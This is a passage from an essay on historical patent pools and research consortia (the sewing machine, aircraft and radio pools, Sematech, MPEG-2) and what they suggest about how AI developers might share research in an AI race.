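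He also credits the pool with freeing the manufacturers to build an industry. Singer's company sold about 13,000 machines in 1860 and 262,316 in 1876. But the company's sales had already tripled between 1855 and 1856, after it began letting customers pay by instalments and before the pool could have made much difference.

Equal access to the patents did not lead to equal sales among the members. Wheeler & Wilson sold the most machines until Singer's company overtook it in 1867, and by 1877 Singer's company had more than half of all sales. Mossoff attributes much of that lead to marketing. AI developers that shared their research methods could also become unequal if one of them had more computing power or more customers.

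### Did the pool slow invention?

Economists had reasons to expect a patent pool to encourage invention, since its members spend less on lawsuits and manufacturers can get all the patents they need from one place. But a company that must share its discoveries may leave the research to others.

Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, used sewing machine industry records to conclude that the pool appears to have discouraged both patenting and innovation, particularly among its members. Because companies sometimes patent more or less for legal reasons without changing how much they invent, Lampe and Moser also examined how many stitches per minute the machines could sew. Those figures supported the same conclusion.

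*Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) explains that the pool lowered the cost of licensing the nine patents needed for an up-to-date machine, as economic theory predicts, but also that members paid lower licence fees than outsiders and faced less risk of lawsuits. In Mossoff's account, however, members themselves paid the full $15 fee. Members no longer sued one another over the shared patents, while an outsider faced all of them together. On one day in February 1859, a federal judge granted orders against the defendants in 15 cases.

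The pool routinely licensed outsiders unless they wanted to copy a member's machine, but Lampe and Moser found that new companies still shifted towards inferior substitutes for the pool's technology. The main alternative to the lockstitch was the chain stitch, which can use a single thread and unravels more easily. Some effort that might have improved the best machines therefore went into working around the pool's patents.

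Mossoff disputes the claim that the pool reduced innovation. He argues that patent counts are an especially poor measure of innovation at leading companies, which depend less on new patents to keep their position. He also considers sewing speed too narrow a measure because it misses improvements in manufacturing and selling, such as interchangeable parts and Singer's advertising.

Mossoff is right that speed is only one kind of progress, but his examples do not show that the pool helped. Singer's company was already advertising heavily before 1856. Willcox & Gibbs, one of the two companies he names as early users of interchangeable parts, was not one of the pool's four members.

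The number of sewing machine patents also kept growing, from 70 by 1855 to 843 by 1867. Lampe and Moser's finding of slower invention can still hold, since a booming industry might have produced even more patents without a pool, but "slower" here means slower than expected. The largest gains in sewing speed had come by 1850, so some slowdown might have happened anyway. Evidence from a single industry gives economists little basis for separating these explanations.

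### Pools in 20 industries under the New Deal

Lampe and Moser therefore turned to the 1930s, when the US government relaxed antitrust enforcement to try to end the Depression. The National Industrial Recovery Act exempted most industries from antitrust law between 1933 and 1935, and strict enforcement did not return until after 1938. Meanwhile, companies in many industries formed pools that regulators might otherwise have stopped.

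The study covers 75,396 patent applications in 20 industries, filed between 1921 and 1948. Lampe and Moser sorted them by subclass, the narrow categories that the US patent office uses for inventions. Of these subclasses, 433 contained at least one pooled patent. The other 828, the comparison group, contained none, but patent examiners had marked them as closely related to the pooled inventions.

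The researchers then compared how patenting changed in the two groups after each pool formed. Suppose applications fell by 5% in the comparison group and by 19% in the pooled group. The 5% might reflect the Depression or a general loss of interest in the industry, so the researchers would attribute only the other 14 percentage points to the pool.

Each additional patent placed in a pool reduced later applications in its subclass by an estimated 14%. The decline built up gradually and was consistently significant from the sixth year. The estimate may be too low, because patenting in the comparison group also fell after a small initial rise, which suggests that the pools discouraged work in neighbouring fields too.

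Companies might form pools in fields where invention is already slowing, which would make the pool a result of the decline and not its cause. Lampe and Moser checked for this and found no significant decline before the pools formed. Patent applications jumped slightly the year before, perhaps because companies were racing to bring more patents to the negotiations. Leaving that year out made little difference to the estimate. The check cannot rule out that companies foresaw a slowdown that had not yet begun.

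Patenting may also have declined because companies in a pool need fewer patents to defend themselves in court. If so, the patents they didn't file might have been mostly trivial. To test this, the researchers gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. The estimated decline shrank from 14% to 11%, so low-value patents account for only a small part of it.

The decline came almost entirely from technologies in which the pool combined patents from competing companies. In an earlier version of the paper, Lampe and Moser attribute the decline to pools of substitute technologies. In colour film, for example, Eastman Kodak and Technicolor were separately trying to replace Technicolor's expensive three-strip method with a cheaper one. They pooled their patents in 1934, which gave Technicolor a virtual monopoly in high-quality colour filming, and work on the cheaper method slowed.

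This is a warning for AI developers, whose finished models are largely substitutes. If two developers were pursuing different routes to the same capability, sharing the results could remove the reason to pursue both. Competition might weaken less if developers shared techniques that work only in combination.

However, the New Deal pools operated with little supervision, and some did more than share patents. The glass industry's pool controlled over 600 patents and 94% of US glass container production. It set production quotas and kept its licensees from adopting competing technologies until the Supreme Court broke it up in the 1940s. A pool approved by regulators, with limits on what its members could agree to, might have a smaller effect on invention.

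Research on more recent pools is mixed. Lampe and Moser cite qualitative evidence of more innovation in compact discs after a pool formed, but data on optical disc drives point to a decline similar to the one in sewing machines. In open-source software, a pool led to a modest increase in new companies in the areas where IBM had contributed patents.

### Slower invention as a harm and as a goal

Economists usually consider slower invention a harm, because buyers wait longer for better and cheaper products. People worried about an AI race might welcome it, because safety researchers gain time if developers that share their methods compete less hard.

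Whether the slowdown helps depends partly on who slows down. In the sewing machine industry, the pool's members slowed the most. That pattern would be more useful in an AI agreement than a slowdown mainly among outsiders, because the leading developers are the most likely to build a dangerous system first.

In the 20 industries, most of the decline was among outsiders. About 97% of the inventions in the study came from companies that did not belong to a pool, and the decline remained when Lampe and Moser removed members' patents from the data. They suggest this happened because outsiders had to face a whole group of companies in court, and because members sometimes divided up markets in ways that made it hard for new companies to enter.

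Holding outsiders back could still make an AI race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. But a larger lead also protects the leaders' power, so an agreement that made the race safer this way would concentrate more power in the group relative to outsiders.

Slower invention is also not necessarily safer. Patent counts and stitches per minute do not measure safety, and companies outside the sewing machine pool kept inventing, partly by turning to a worse stitch. AI developers that could not use the group's methods might likewise turn to less well understood ones, and any safety rules in the agreement would not bind them.

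Patents probably matter less in AI than they did for sewing machines, since the leading developers rely heavily on secrecy and computing power. These developers could still put outsiders at a disadvantage by sharing research only among themselves. Offering the same research to outsiders would reduce that disadvantage, but how much would depend on the terms. The sewing machine pool offered licences to most companies that asked, and its members still kept their advantage.

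## The aircraft and radio pools: sharing inventions not yet made

The owners of the sewing machine patents shared inventions that already existed. In 1917, American aircraft manufacturers went further by promising each other the use of patents they did not yet have. Between 1919 and 1921, a group of electrical companies made long-term patent deals in radio. The US government pushed the companies in both industries towards agreement. The aircraft pool was open to almost any manufacturer, while the radio companies divided the business among themselves and later charged outsiders heavily to enter it.

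### How the aircraft makers came to an agreement

The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with a mechanism that kept the aircraft level by twisting its wings. They patented it in 1906. Glenn Curtiss's aircraft used hinged wing flaps instead, and by 1915 every manufacturer had adopted flaps. According to *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988), the Wrights' patent claimed any system that moved the two sides of the wings in opposite directions, so the brothers argued that it covered flaps too.

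The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909 and won in 1914. Curtiss then hired the lawyer who had defended Henry Ford in a similar case, and on his advice slightly changed how the flaps worked, so the Wright company had to sue again. Orville Wright sold the company, and its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded 5% of the price of each aircraft from every manufacturer, with a minimum of $10,000 a year.

By then the United States was close to entering the First World War. In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement, and in March Congress gave the military $1 million to buy aircraft patents or take them by compulsory purchase. A government research committee proposed a pool. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* reports that the committee offered a royalty of 1.25% and promised the manufacturers more orders if they accepted. Wright-Martin resisted but eventually gave in.

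Barnett (2016), in *The Anti Commons Revisited*, explains why Wright-Martin had so little choice. Under a 1910 law, as courts then read it, a patent owner could not stop another company from building aircraft for the government. The owner could only sue the government for compensation afterwards, which was slow and expensive. In 1917 the military bought almost 94% of the aircraft sold in the United States, so Wright-Martin could not block production and had hardly any other customers.

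### What members promised

The pool covered 130 patents at the start. Any "responsible" manufacturer could join by paying $1,000, plus $200 for each aircraft it built. Of that $200, Wright-Martin received $135, Curtiss's company $40 and the association that ran the pool $25. Payments to Wright-Martin would stop when they reached $2 million or its patent expired, and Curtiss's company would then receive $175 an aircraft, up to the same limit. In 1918 the secretary of the navy again raised the threat of condemnation, and the members agreed to halve the royalty.

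Members could use all other patents on aircraft structures, including future ones, for free, with an exception for outstanding inventions. A new patent could earn royalties if it gave aircraft a function nobody had achieved before, made a long-wanted idea commercially practical, departed radically from earlier practice, or had cost a great deal to buy or develop. The other members could still use the invention and could dispute only the price, which three arbitrators settled. The association's board chose one arbitrator, the member claiming payment chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody could appeal their decision to a court.

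The pool paid well for the main inventions that existed when it began and very little for later ones. By 1933 it had paid out $4.36 million in royalties. The Wright and Curtiss companies had received $2 million each, which left about 8% of the total for everyone else. The pool had grown to 750 patents by 1935. Members had brought 159 of them to arbitration since 1929, and the arbitrators awarded money for 51 and refused it for 87.

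Bittlingmayer uses a simple model to explain why companies might accept such terms. Suppose a company's patents are worth $10 million to the other manufacturers, and theirs are worth $10 million to it. If everyone charges royalties, some useful inventions go unused because the price is too high. In his example, this loses a quarter of the value, and the buyer and seller of each licence split the rest equally. The company then gains $7.5 million, half from royalties and half from using the others' patents, after paying for them. If everyone shares freely, it gains the full $10 million.

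Free sharing is better for a company as long as the others' patents are worth at least 60% as much to it as its own are to them. If its own patents were worth $20 million to the others, it would gain $11.25 million by charging and only $10 million by sharing, so it would stay out. Bittlingmayer thinks this is probably why the pool had to pay Wright-Martin and Curtiss's company. He also says the pool had to include future patents because otherwise each member would have kept back its next valuable invention to charge for it, and the agreement would have broken down.

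The aircraft makers' solution could be useful to AI developers. A front-runner has little reason to accept equal terms, but it might accept a fixed payment for its existing lead and agree to share future inventions while nobody knows who will make them. However, Wright-Martin accepted such a bargain only under threat of something worse.

Members also promised to share future inventions, but they could withdraw at any time and leave behind only the patents they had already put in the pool. A company that expected a great invention could therefore leave before patenting it, although the chance of an arbitrated royalty gave it some reason to stay. Under a similar agreement, an AI developer with a powerful unreleased model could leave before sharing it, and its partners might not learn about the model until the developer had left.

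The pool also covered only aircraft structures, not engines, so it did not cover the jet engine, one of the most important aviation inventions of the period. An AI agreement that listed the techniques to be shared could similarly omit the decisive one.

### Had patents really held the industry back?

Officials justified the pool by saying that the patent dispute was damaging American aviation. Katznelson and Howells (2015) argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* that government officials invented this claim to persuade Congress to authorise condemnation. They say that manufacturers faced no patent barriers in a market dominated by government demand, and that officials used the threat of condemnation to force royalties down. If they are right, the pool shows what a powerful buyer can impose but provides little evidence about whether sharing frees an industry from deadlock.

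Barnett checked almost all of their original sources and largely agrees with them. A court ordered Curtiss to stop production in 1910, but judges suspended the order within months. New manufacturers kept appearing, with at least 23 in 1909, 52 in 1910 and 64 in 1911. When the US military placed its first large order in 1916, it bought 74 aircraft from Curtiss's company and none from the Wrights' successor.

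A more obvious problem for American aviation was a lack of customers. From 1908 to 1913, Germany and France each spent $22 million on military aviation, while the United States spent $430,000. American production rose to more than 14,000 aircraft in 1918, then fell to 263 in 1922. The pool was in force throughout that collapse, so war orders explain output much better than the patent dispute does.

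Some evidence suggests that the patents did hinder manufacturers. Bittlingmayer reports that some companies hesitated to take military contracts for fear of being sued, and that Wright-Martin got as much as $1,000 an aircraft from others. Barnett's own figures show the number of new manufacturers falling from 64 in 1911 to 19 in 1914, while the first lawsuit was still going on. That fall could have many causes, but it means the entry figures do not fully rule out harm from the patents. However, the historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015), found "little solid evidence" of any serious effect. The dispute was probably expensive and worrying for manufacturers, but not the deadlock that officials described.

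Katznelson and Howells also suspect that the pool did harm. In a short version of their argument, *How the US government invented and exploited the “patent troll” hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), they calculate that the pool reduced the Wright royalty to about 1%, and they note that patenting declined afterwards and sales grew little for a decade. They offer the link between the pool and these trends only as a hypothesis, which is hard to test because military orders collapsed at about the same time.

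The pool may have helped keep the two main rivals separate for a while. According to Barnett, the Wright company reportedly tried to end the dispute in 1916 by merging with Curtiss's, but gave up for fear of antitrust law. The pool removed the dispute as a reason to merge. The companies still merged in 1929, forming Curtiss-Wright.

### The case against sharing future inventions

Critics began attacking the pool as an "air trust" within weeks of its creation. One witness told Congress that officials had investigated it at least 20 times by 1935. It survived every time, and a federal report that year called it "the very antithesis of monopoly".

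The Justice Department took the opposite view in March 1972, when it sued the association and 20 manufacturers. In its complaint, *United States of America v. Manufacturers Aircraft Association, Inc* (1972), the department objected to the promise to share all aircraft patents "now or hereafter owned". It also objected to a rule barring members from buying an outside inventor's patent on terms that kept the other members from getting it too. The department alleged that the agreement had suppressed competition in research and delayed new inventions.

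A manufacturer gains less from an invention if its rivals may use it at once, usually for free. An outside inventor also gets a lower price if no buyer can pay for exclusive use. Donald Baker, a government antitrust lawyer whom Bittlingmayer quotes, said in 1973 that the pool was "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". He meant this as a criticism, but it also fairly describes what an advance agreement would offer AI developers.

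Open membership arguably made this problem worse. By 1966 the eight largest manufacturers did 88% of the country's aircraft work, and all eight belonged to the pool. Letting everyone in reduces the group's power over outsiders, but it also leaves few companies with a full incentive to invent something the others lack.

The companies settled without a trial, and the court entered a final judgment in November 1975 that ended the pool, so no court decided whether sharing had slowed invention. Bittlingmayer doubts that it had, because members could still compete on price, on designs that used the shared patents, and on engines and instruments. He also found that pool patents made up only 7.8% of new American aerospace patents between 1968 and 1972. This shows that plenty of invention went on outside the pool, but not how much the members would have invented without it. Estimating that would have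 required a comparison group like Lampe and Moser's.

Hanlon and Jaworski (2019), in *Spillover Effects of IP Protection in the Inter-war Aircraft Industry*, tested the underlying incentive more directly. In 1926 Congress gave manufacturers of military aircraft stronger rights over new airframe designs, but not engines. Innovation then increased in airframes and slowed in engines. The first result supports the Justice Department's view that companies invent more when they can keep the reward. The second shows that changing the reward for one technology can affect work on another. If AI developers shared their algorithms, for example, they might put more effort into getting computing power. However, the study examines a change in the law, not the effect of the pool, which was in force before and after that change.

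### Radio companies divide the field

The radio industry had its own patent dispute. The Marconi company owned a patent on a vacuum tube that could detect radio waves. Lee De Forest added a third element to the tube, which allowed it to amplify and transmit as well. In 1916 a court ruled that De Forest had infringed Marconi's patent, and Marconi admitted infringing De Forest's. The telephone company AT&T held rights to De Forest's tube, and electrical companies held rights to other parts of the technology.

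When the United States entered the First World War, the government let its suppliers use any patent they needed and left the owners to claim compensation later. *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941), by the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, credits this forced sharing with producing practical radiotelephone transmitters for the war. Sharing can therefore speed up development when it combines parts that work only together. An agreement among AI developers to share complementary techniques might also speed up development, which would be unwelcome if the agreement was meant to slow a race.

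The patent problem was expected to return after the war. In 1919 General Electric (GE) was negotiating to sell the British Marconi company exclusive rights to its alternator, then considered critical for long-distance transmission. After a senior US naval officer objected to foreign control of the device, GE created a new American company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over Marconi's American business.

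The Navy was in a strong position. According to Barnett, it had acquired wireless stations, had bought or seized important patents from a German company, and could use other people's patents without being stopped by a court. RCA's charter also gave a military representative a non-voting seat on the board. But Marconi and De Forest had already made a deal in April 1919 that put the improved tube on sale, so the government did not have to rescue the industry from deadlock. Barnett concludes that the companies would probably have reached an agreement without the Navy, but that the Navy changed the kind of agreement they reached.

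RCA signed cross-licences with GE in 1919, AT&T in 1920 and the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse in 1921. The United Fruit Company, which used radio to direct its banana ships, was a smaller partner. Together the companies controlled about 2,000 patents. They also divided the industry by field of use:

- Only GE and Westinghouse could make radio receivers.
- Only RCA could sell those receivers. It had to buy 60% of them from GE and 40% from Westinghouse.
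- Only AT&T could make, lease or sell broadcasting transmitters. It also kept telephone and telegraph services that ran over wires.

A member of the aircraft pool could use any shared patent to build aircraft that competed with the inventor's. A radio company could use the shared patents only in its own field. The cross-licences ended the lawsuits and most of the competition between the companies.

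It is less clear how far the radio companies promised to share future inventions. The licence between RCA and AT&T was royalty-free and ran for ten years, which suggests that they expected to exchange more than the patents they already owned. Time's *Radio Monopoly?* reports a Federal Trade Commission complaint that the companies had combined to keep control of the industry "beyond the life of existing patents". That charge would make most sense if they were pooling new patents as the old ones expired, but the commission later dropped the case.

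The companies divided rights to a market they could not foresee. When GE created RCA, people used radio mainly to send messages between ships and across oceans, and public broadcasting was still a year away. As RCA's sales of radio equipment rose from about $1.5 million in 1921 to $50 million in 1924, the exclusive right to sell receivers became extremely valuable. AT&T claimed that the 1920 agreement gave it exclusive rights to transmitters, but in 1926 it sold its main station and network to RCA and let the RCA group make transmitters too.

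AI developers would face the same problem if they divided their industry by use, with one taking medicine, for example, and another taking software. Most of the gains might come from a single field and go to the company that happened to hold it. Sharing a percentage of all profits would avoid this, because nobody would have to predict which fields would be profitable.

### What outsiders had to pay

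RCA controlled the manufacture and sale of radio tubes until an important patent expired in November 1922. As demand for receivers grew, RCA began to license other companies to make receivers. The fee was 7.5% of sales, with a minimum of $100,000 a year. The minimum was more than 7.5% of sales for any manufacturer that sold less than about $1.33 million a year. One with sales of $500,000 would have had to pay a fifth of its revenue.

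In the late 1920s the magazine Radio Broadcast reported that all the large producers, which accounted for about three quarters of the industry's volume, had taken licences. The rest could not or would not meet the terms. The licence required manufacturers to fit their receivers with tubes from RCA or its subsidiary. According to the magazine, this clause had "virtually destroyed" the independent tube industry.

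The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint in 1928, but the Justice Department sued the companies in 1930. The threat of a trial helped small manufacturers more than ten years of private bargaining had. During the case, the minimum royalty fell from $100,000 to $10,000 and the rate from 7.5% to 5%. The manufacturer with sales of $500,000 would now have paid $25,000 instead of $100,000.

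The companies settled in 1932. Time's *Big Pool Punned* reports that GE and Westinghouse agreed to give up their 51% of RCA's shares and withdraw their directors, and that RCA would license the patents to everyone, including GE and Westinghouse, at the same rates. Barnett, however, reports that the two companies kept royalty-free licences until 1954. Either way, outsiders had much better access to the patents than before.

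The settlement broke up the group and so reduced its members' combined power over everyone else, but it also left RCA larger and more independent. RCA could now make transmitters and other equipment that its owners had kept for themselves. By 1941, according to the Federal Communications Commission, it was a leading manufacturer of both receivers and transmitters, and its subsidiary NBC supplied programmes to about a quarter of the country's radio stations.

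### How much difference did open membership make?

| | Aircraft pool | Radio cross-licences |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Any "responsible" manufacturer | A few large companies |
| Use of shared patents | Any aircraft | Each company's own field |
| Cost of entry | $1,000, plus $200 an aircraft (later $100) | 7.5% of sales, at least $100,000 a year (later 5% and $10,000) |
| What the government wanted | Cheap aircraft for the war | American control of radio |
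| End | Settlement of an antitrust suit, 1975 | Settlement of an antitrust suit, 1932 |

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the aircraft pool let newcomers in. Its rules gave a new manufacturer the same patents as the leader at a modest price. Bittlingmayer's figures for American passenger airlines show that Douglas, which was not a founding member, had built none of their aircraft in 1932, 93% by 1944 and 27% by 1965, when Boeing was ahead. One company could still dominate the market under open access, but rivals could overtake it.

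The industries' customers mattered at least as much as the pools' membership, though. The military bought more than three quarters of American aircraft in every year from 1917 to 1924, and a buyer that large can keep several suppliers in business whatever the patent terms are. Aircraft sales also collapsed after the war, which left the founders little to protect. Radio companies sold to the public in a market that grew more than thirtyfold in three years, so they had far more to gain by keeping competitors out.

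The government's interests also partly explain open membership. As the main buyer of aircraft, the government benefited when many suppliers could use every patent. In radio, the Navy wanted an American company strong enough to replace a British one, and a group of large companies with exclusive fields suited that aim. Government pressure overcame the holdouts in aircraft and helped bring the radio companies together, but it spread power only where the government gained from having more competitors.

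The fall in RCA's royalties is a better test of entry terms because it happened within a single industry. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia article on the case, the 1932 settlement helped new competitors enter. But the change came during the Depression, when many companies were failing and others were cutting prices, so its effect is hard to isolate.

A government would find it harder to put this kind of pressure on AI developers. A patent is a public document, so once the owner loses the right to sue, any competent manufacturer can use the invention. The most valuable knowledge in AI is secret, so removing a legal right would not be enough to make a developer share it. The company would have to hand over its model weights or explain its methods. AI developers also have many customers besides the government, whereas Wright-Martin had almost none.

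Even a government that can force an agreement may not honor it. After the war, American officials apparently tried to avoid the aircraft royalty by ordering from companies outside the pool. The association had to sue the government to get the money.

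## Sematech: rival chipmakers share research

Patent pool members share inventions that are already public, but AI developers would have to explain their secret methods to rivals. American chipmakers agreed to something similar in 1987, when they founded a research consortium called Sematech.

Japan had overtaken the United States in chip production two years earlier, and advisers to the Defense Department feared that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. Congress agreed to match the companies' contributions with up to $100 million a year to help American companies get ahead of foreign competitors. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), the consortium planned to master a new generation of production technology by 1993, six to twelve months before the leading foreign chipmakers.

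### Who paid, and who got the results

The 14 members included IBM, Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and AT&T, and together they had about 80% of the country's chipmaking capacity. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member paid 1% of its annual chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $5 billion therefore paid 0.3%, while one with sales of $50 million would have paid 2%. SEMATECH's final report to the Defense Department (1997) put total contributions at $863 million from members and $848 million from the government.

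More than half of the 400 technical staff at Sematech's laboratory in Austin, Texas, were engineers on loan from members. They stayed for 6 to 30 months, then took what they had learned back to their employers. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM, AT&T Contributing Technology to Sematech* (1988) reports that two members, IBM and AT&T, also agreed to give Sematech everything needed to manufacture certain advanced memory chips, including one that IBM had not yet begun to produce in volume.

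IBM and AT&T may have been generous partly because they used chips in their own products and would gain if chips improved. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) describes a study of share prices that fits this explanation. Sematech's technical announcements raised the value of members that both made and used chips, but had little effect on specialist chipmakers such as Intel.

At first, members had exclusive use of Sematech's findings for two years, after which other American companies could license them for a nominal fee. Equipment makers that developed a machine with Sematech's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Non-members and equipment makers objected. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that Sematech relaxed the equipment rule in 1991 because American suppliers needed to sell worldwide to succeed. Members could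 still order new machines first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months. Sematech also dropped the two-year rule.

### What members kept to themselves

Members kept their chip designs and in-house research results to themselves. The original plan was for them to improve their production processes together, but in its second year Sematech began shifting towards helping their equipment suppliers. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, say the main reason was that members did not want to share processes critical to their success in the market. GAO gives another reason. An internal study had found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival.

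Some of this secrecy was unnecessary. GAO reports that when members did share information, they often found they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

Sematech lost some members over its shift towards suppliers. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in 1992, and Harris followed in 1993. All three complained that Sematech was giving cash to equipment companies instead of developing processes for more advanced chips. Members had to give two years' notice before leaving, whereas aircraft manufacturers could leave their pool at any time.

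Other companies never joined. GAO interviewed executives at ten non-members, and most said their companies were too small to afford the minimum fee. The ten companies had gained little or nothing from Sematech's research, although five of the executives thought it was helping the American industry as a whole. Sematech also turned away foreign-owned companies. Irwin and Klenow report that it refused Hitachi's American subsidiary in 1988, while Flamm and Wang report that it refused NEC that year.

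### What the 1984 research law allowed

Sematech's chairman, Charles Sporck, credited this cooperation to the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, so a court cannot condemn one automatically. It also reduces the damages owed by ventures, such as Sematech, that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Someone who wins an ordinary antitrust case can collect three times their loss, but against one of these ventures they can collect only the loss itself, plus interest and legal costs.

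The law makes cooperation less risky but does not make it immune from antitrust suits. It does not protect members of a venture if they exchange information about prices, costs or profits beyond what the research requires, or if they agree on how to market their products. A contract to share research therefore fits the law much more easily than a contract to share profits.

Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993, but reduced damages for it only if the main production facilities were in the United States. In 2004 it added organisations that set technical standards. Companies had registered more than 575 consortia under the law by the end of 1995, according to Ham and colleagues.

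### Did members do less research?

Irwin and Klenow tested how Sematech affected its members' research spending, using financial data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American companies, including six members. After Sematech began, average research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales among members, and from 7.4% to 11.3% among the other companies. New companies that spent heavily on research might explain part of the second increase, so they compared each company with its own past and adjusted for its age and for industry-wide changes.

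Sematech membership lowered research spending by an estimated 1 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. In 1991 the members in the study had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research, including what they paid to Sematech. If membership lowered their spending by 1.4 points, they would have spent about $2.5 billion without it. The difference of $300 million is about 12% of the members' research and 9% of all the research in the sample.

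This could mean that members stopped duplicating one another's work. Suppose 14 companies would each spend $1 million testing the same machine. If Sematech tests it once, they save $13 million and learn just as much. But it could also mean that members made less effort and learned less, as Lampe and Moser's results suggest happened in some patent pools. A company's accounts would look the same in either case.

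Irwin and Klenow favour the first explanation, though productivity figures varied too much from year to year to settle the matter. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former members how Sematech had affected their spending, only five answered. Three reported no effect, and two said it had made their research more efficient, so they could spend less. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. The similar trade secrets that GAO describes also suggest duplication. But much of this evidence comes from the companies, which would be unlikely to admit to making less effort.

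Flamm and Wang doubt that the data can support an estimate as precise as 9%. They reran the original analysis and found two sets of results swapped in the published tables. One estimate, reported as a fall of about 1 percentage point, should have been about a hundredth of a point. The comparison group was also a poor match, because 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang used more comparable companies and added data up to 1998, the estimates varied widely. They conclude that Sematech seems to have reduced members' spending somewhat, but the 9% figure is best treated as a rough guess.

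They also argue that sharing can lead companies to start projects they would otherwise reject. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary research before they can spend $20 million on a product that will earn $40 million. Alone, each would lose $10 million, so neither begins. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $35 million and gains $5 million, so both go ahead. An AI agreement that made basic research cheaper could likewise lead to more development.

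American chipmakers regained the lead from Japan in 1992, but how much Sematech contributed is unclear. Irwin and Klenow point out that the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had moved from memory chips towards microprocessors. Sematech's members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, which is better evidence of its value.

### When cooperation slows research

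In 1988 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published a model in which the effect of cooperation depends on how much research leaks between rivals. Two companies decide how much to spend on research to lower their production costs, and part of each company's improvement leaks to the other. They can choose their research budgets separately, or together to maximise their combined profit. They then compete for customers.

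When one company lowers its costs, it takes customers from its rival. But if some of the improvement leaks, the rival's costs fall too. In this model, the rival loses overall when less than half leaks and gains when more than half does. A company that sets its research budget alone ignores the effect on its rival, while companies that set their budgets together take it into account. Cooperation therefore lowers research spending when less than half leaks and raises it when more than half does.

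For example, suppose that each company's product costs $40 a unit to make, and that the price is $100 minus the total number of units sold. A company must spend 2*x*² dollars on research to lower its own cost by *x* dollars a unit. Each company then spends:

| Share of research that leaks | Budgets chosen separately | Budgets chosen together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $93 | $38 |
| 50% | $65 | $65 |
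| 80% | $41 | $107 |

Companies can also share their results deliberately, which raises leakage to 100%. If they still choose their budgets separately, each spends only $28, because its rival gets the full benefit of whatever it discovers. If they choose their budgets together, each spends $147. Flamm and Wang report the same pattern in the wider research on joint ventures, where sharing results without coordinating budgets produces the least progress and doing both produces the most.

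Progress can slow much less than spending does. If the companies in the example begin with 20% leakage and then share everything while keeping separate budgets, their spending falls by 70%. But research still cuts their costs by $7.50 a unit, compared with $8.18 before sharing, because each company benefits fully from the other's work. Developers that shared all their findings might therefore slow the race only slightly, and they could speed it up if they also planned their research together for profit. This model leaves out the risk of disaster, which in Gan's race model gives developers another reason to slow down.

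How much knowledge leaks between AI developers probably depends on whether a model has been released. Rivals can distil a public model by training their own models on its answers, and researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. Open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind the best public ones, though partly because of independent work. Outsiders cannot distil a model they can't access, and developers closely guard the details of their internal research.

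A three-month delay before a discovery leaks could also be very valuable to a developer that uses a new model in that time to improve the next one. The most dangerous part of an AI race therefore probably resembles the low-leakage case, in which companies spend more on research when they decide separately than when they decide together. This is a judgement, though, because the share that leaks is hard to measure.

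### What members never had to share

Sematech's charter barred it from making chips for sale. It produced general knowledge about chipmaking, which members used to make competing products. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of Sematech's research funds supported projects meant to give usable results within one to three years. But no member had promised to give its rivals a winning product or a share of the profits from one, so Sematech offers no evidence about whether a winner would keep such a promise.

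Methods are also harder to separate from products in AI, because a developer with enough computing power can turn a better training method directly into a better model. Chipmakers were reluctant to share even their production processes, so AI developers would probably be at least as reluctant to share their training methods.

Chipmakers cooperated more willingly when coming first was a burden. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier industry change to larger silicon wafers, the discs from which chips are cut. Their representatives told Ham and colleagues that the cost of leading had outweighed the benefit of getting the new equipment first. For the next change, 13 companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan set up a joint programme in 1995 to test the equipment. AI developers might find it similarly easy to share the cost of safety tests that none wants to pay for alone,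 but much harder to share a decisive capability, because they expect coming first to bring the largest reward.

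## Video compression pools and the companies that stayed out

Patent owners that stay out of a video compression pool can do more damage than the chipmakers that stayed out of Sematech, which could not stop its members from making chips. A device that follows a technical standard may need licenses to dozens of patents, and the owner of any one of them can sue. Most of the patents for MPEG-2, the 1990s standard behind DVDs and digital television, went into a single pool. The owners of patents for a later standard, HEVC, split into several pools, and some joined none.

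### How the MPEG-2 pool won approval

MPEG-2 shrinks video by leaving out repeated detail, such as blue sky that looks the same across the picture or from one frame to the next. The international committee that wrote the standard finished it in November 1994, but by the middle of 1993 its members already expected several companies' patents to cover it. They recommended looking for a way to license most or all of those patents together.

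CableLabs, a research organisation run by cable television companies, paid for a patent search. A patent lawyer and an engineer went through about 8,000 patent abstracts and studied 800 patents held by more than 100 owners in total. The search led to a pool of 27 patents belonging to Columbia University and eight companies, including Sony and Philips. A new company, MPEG LA, would license them.

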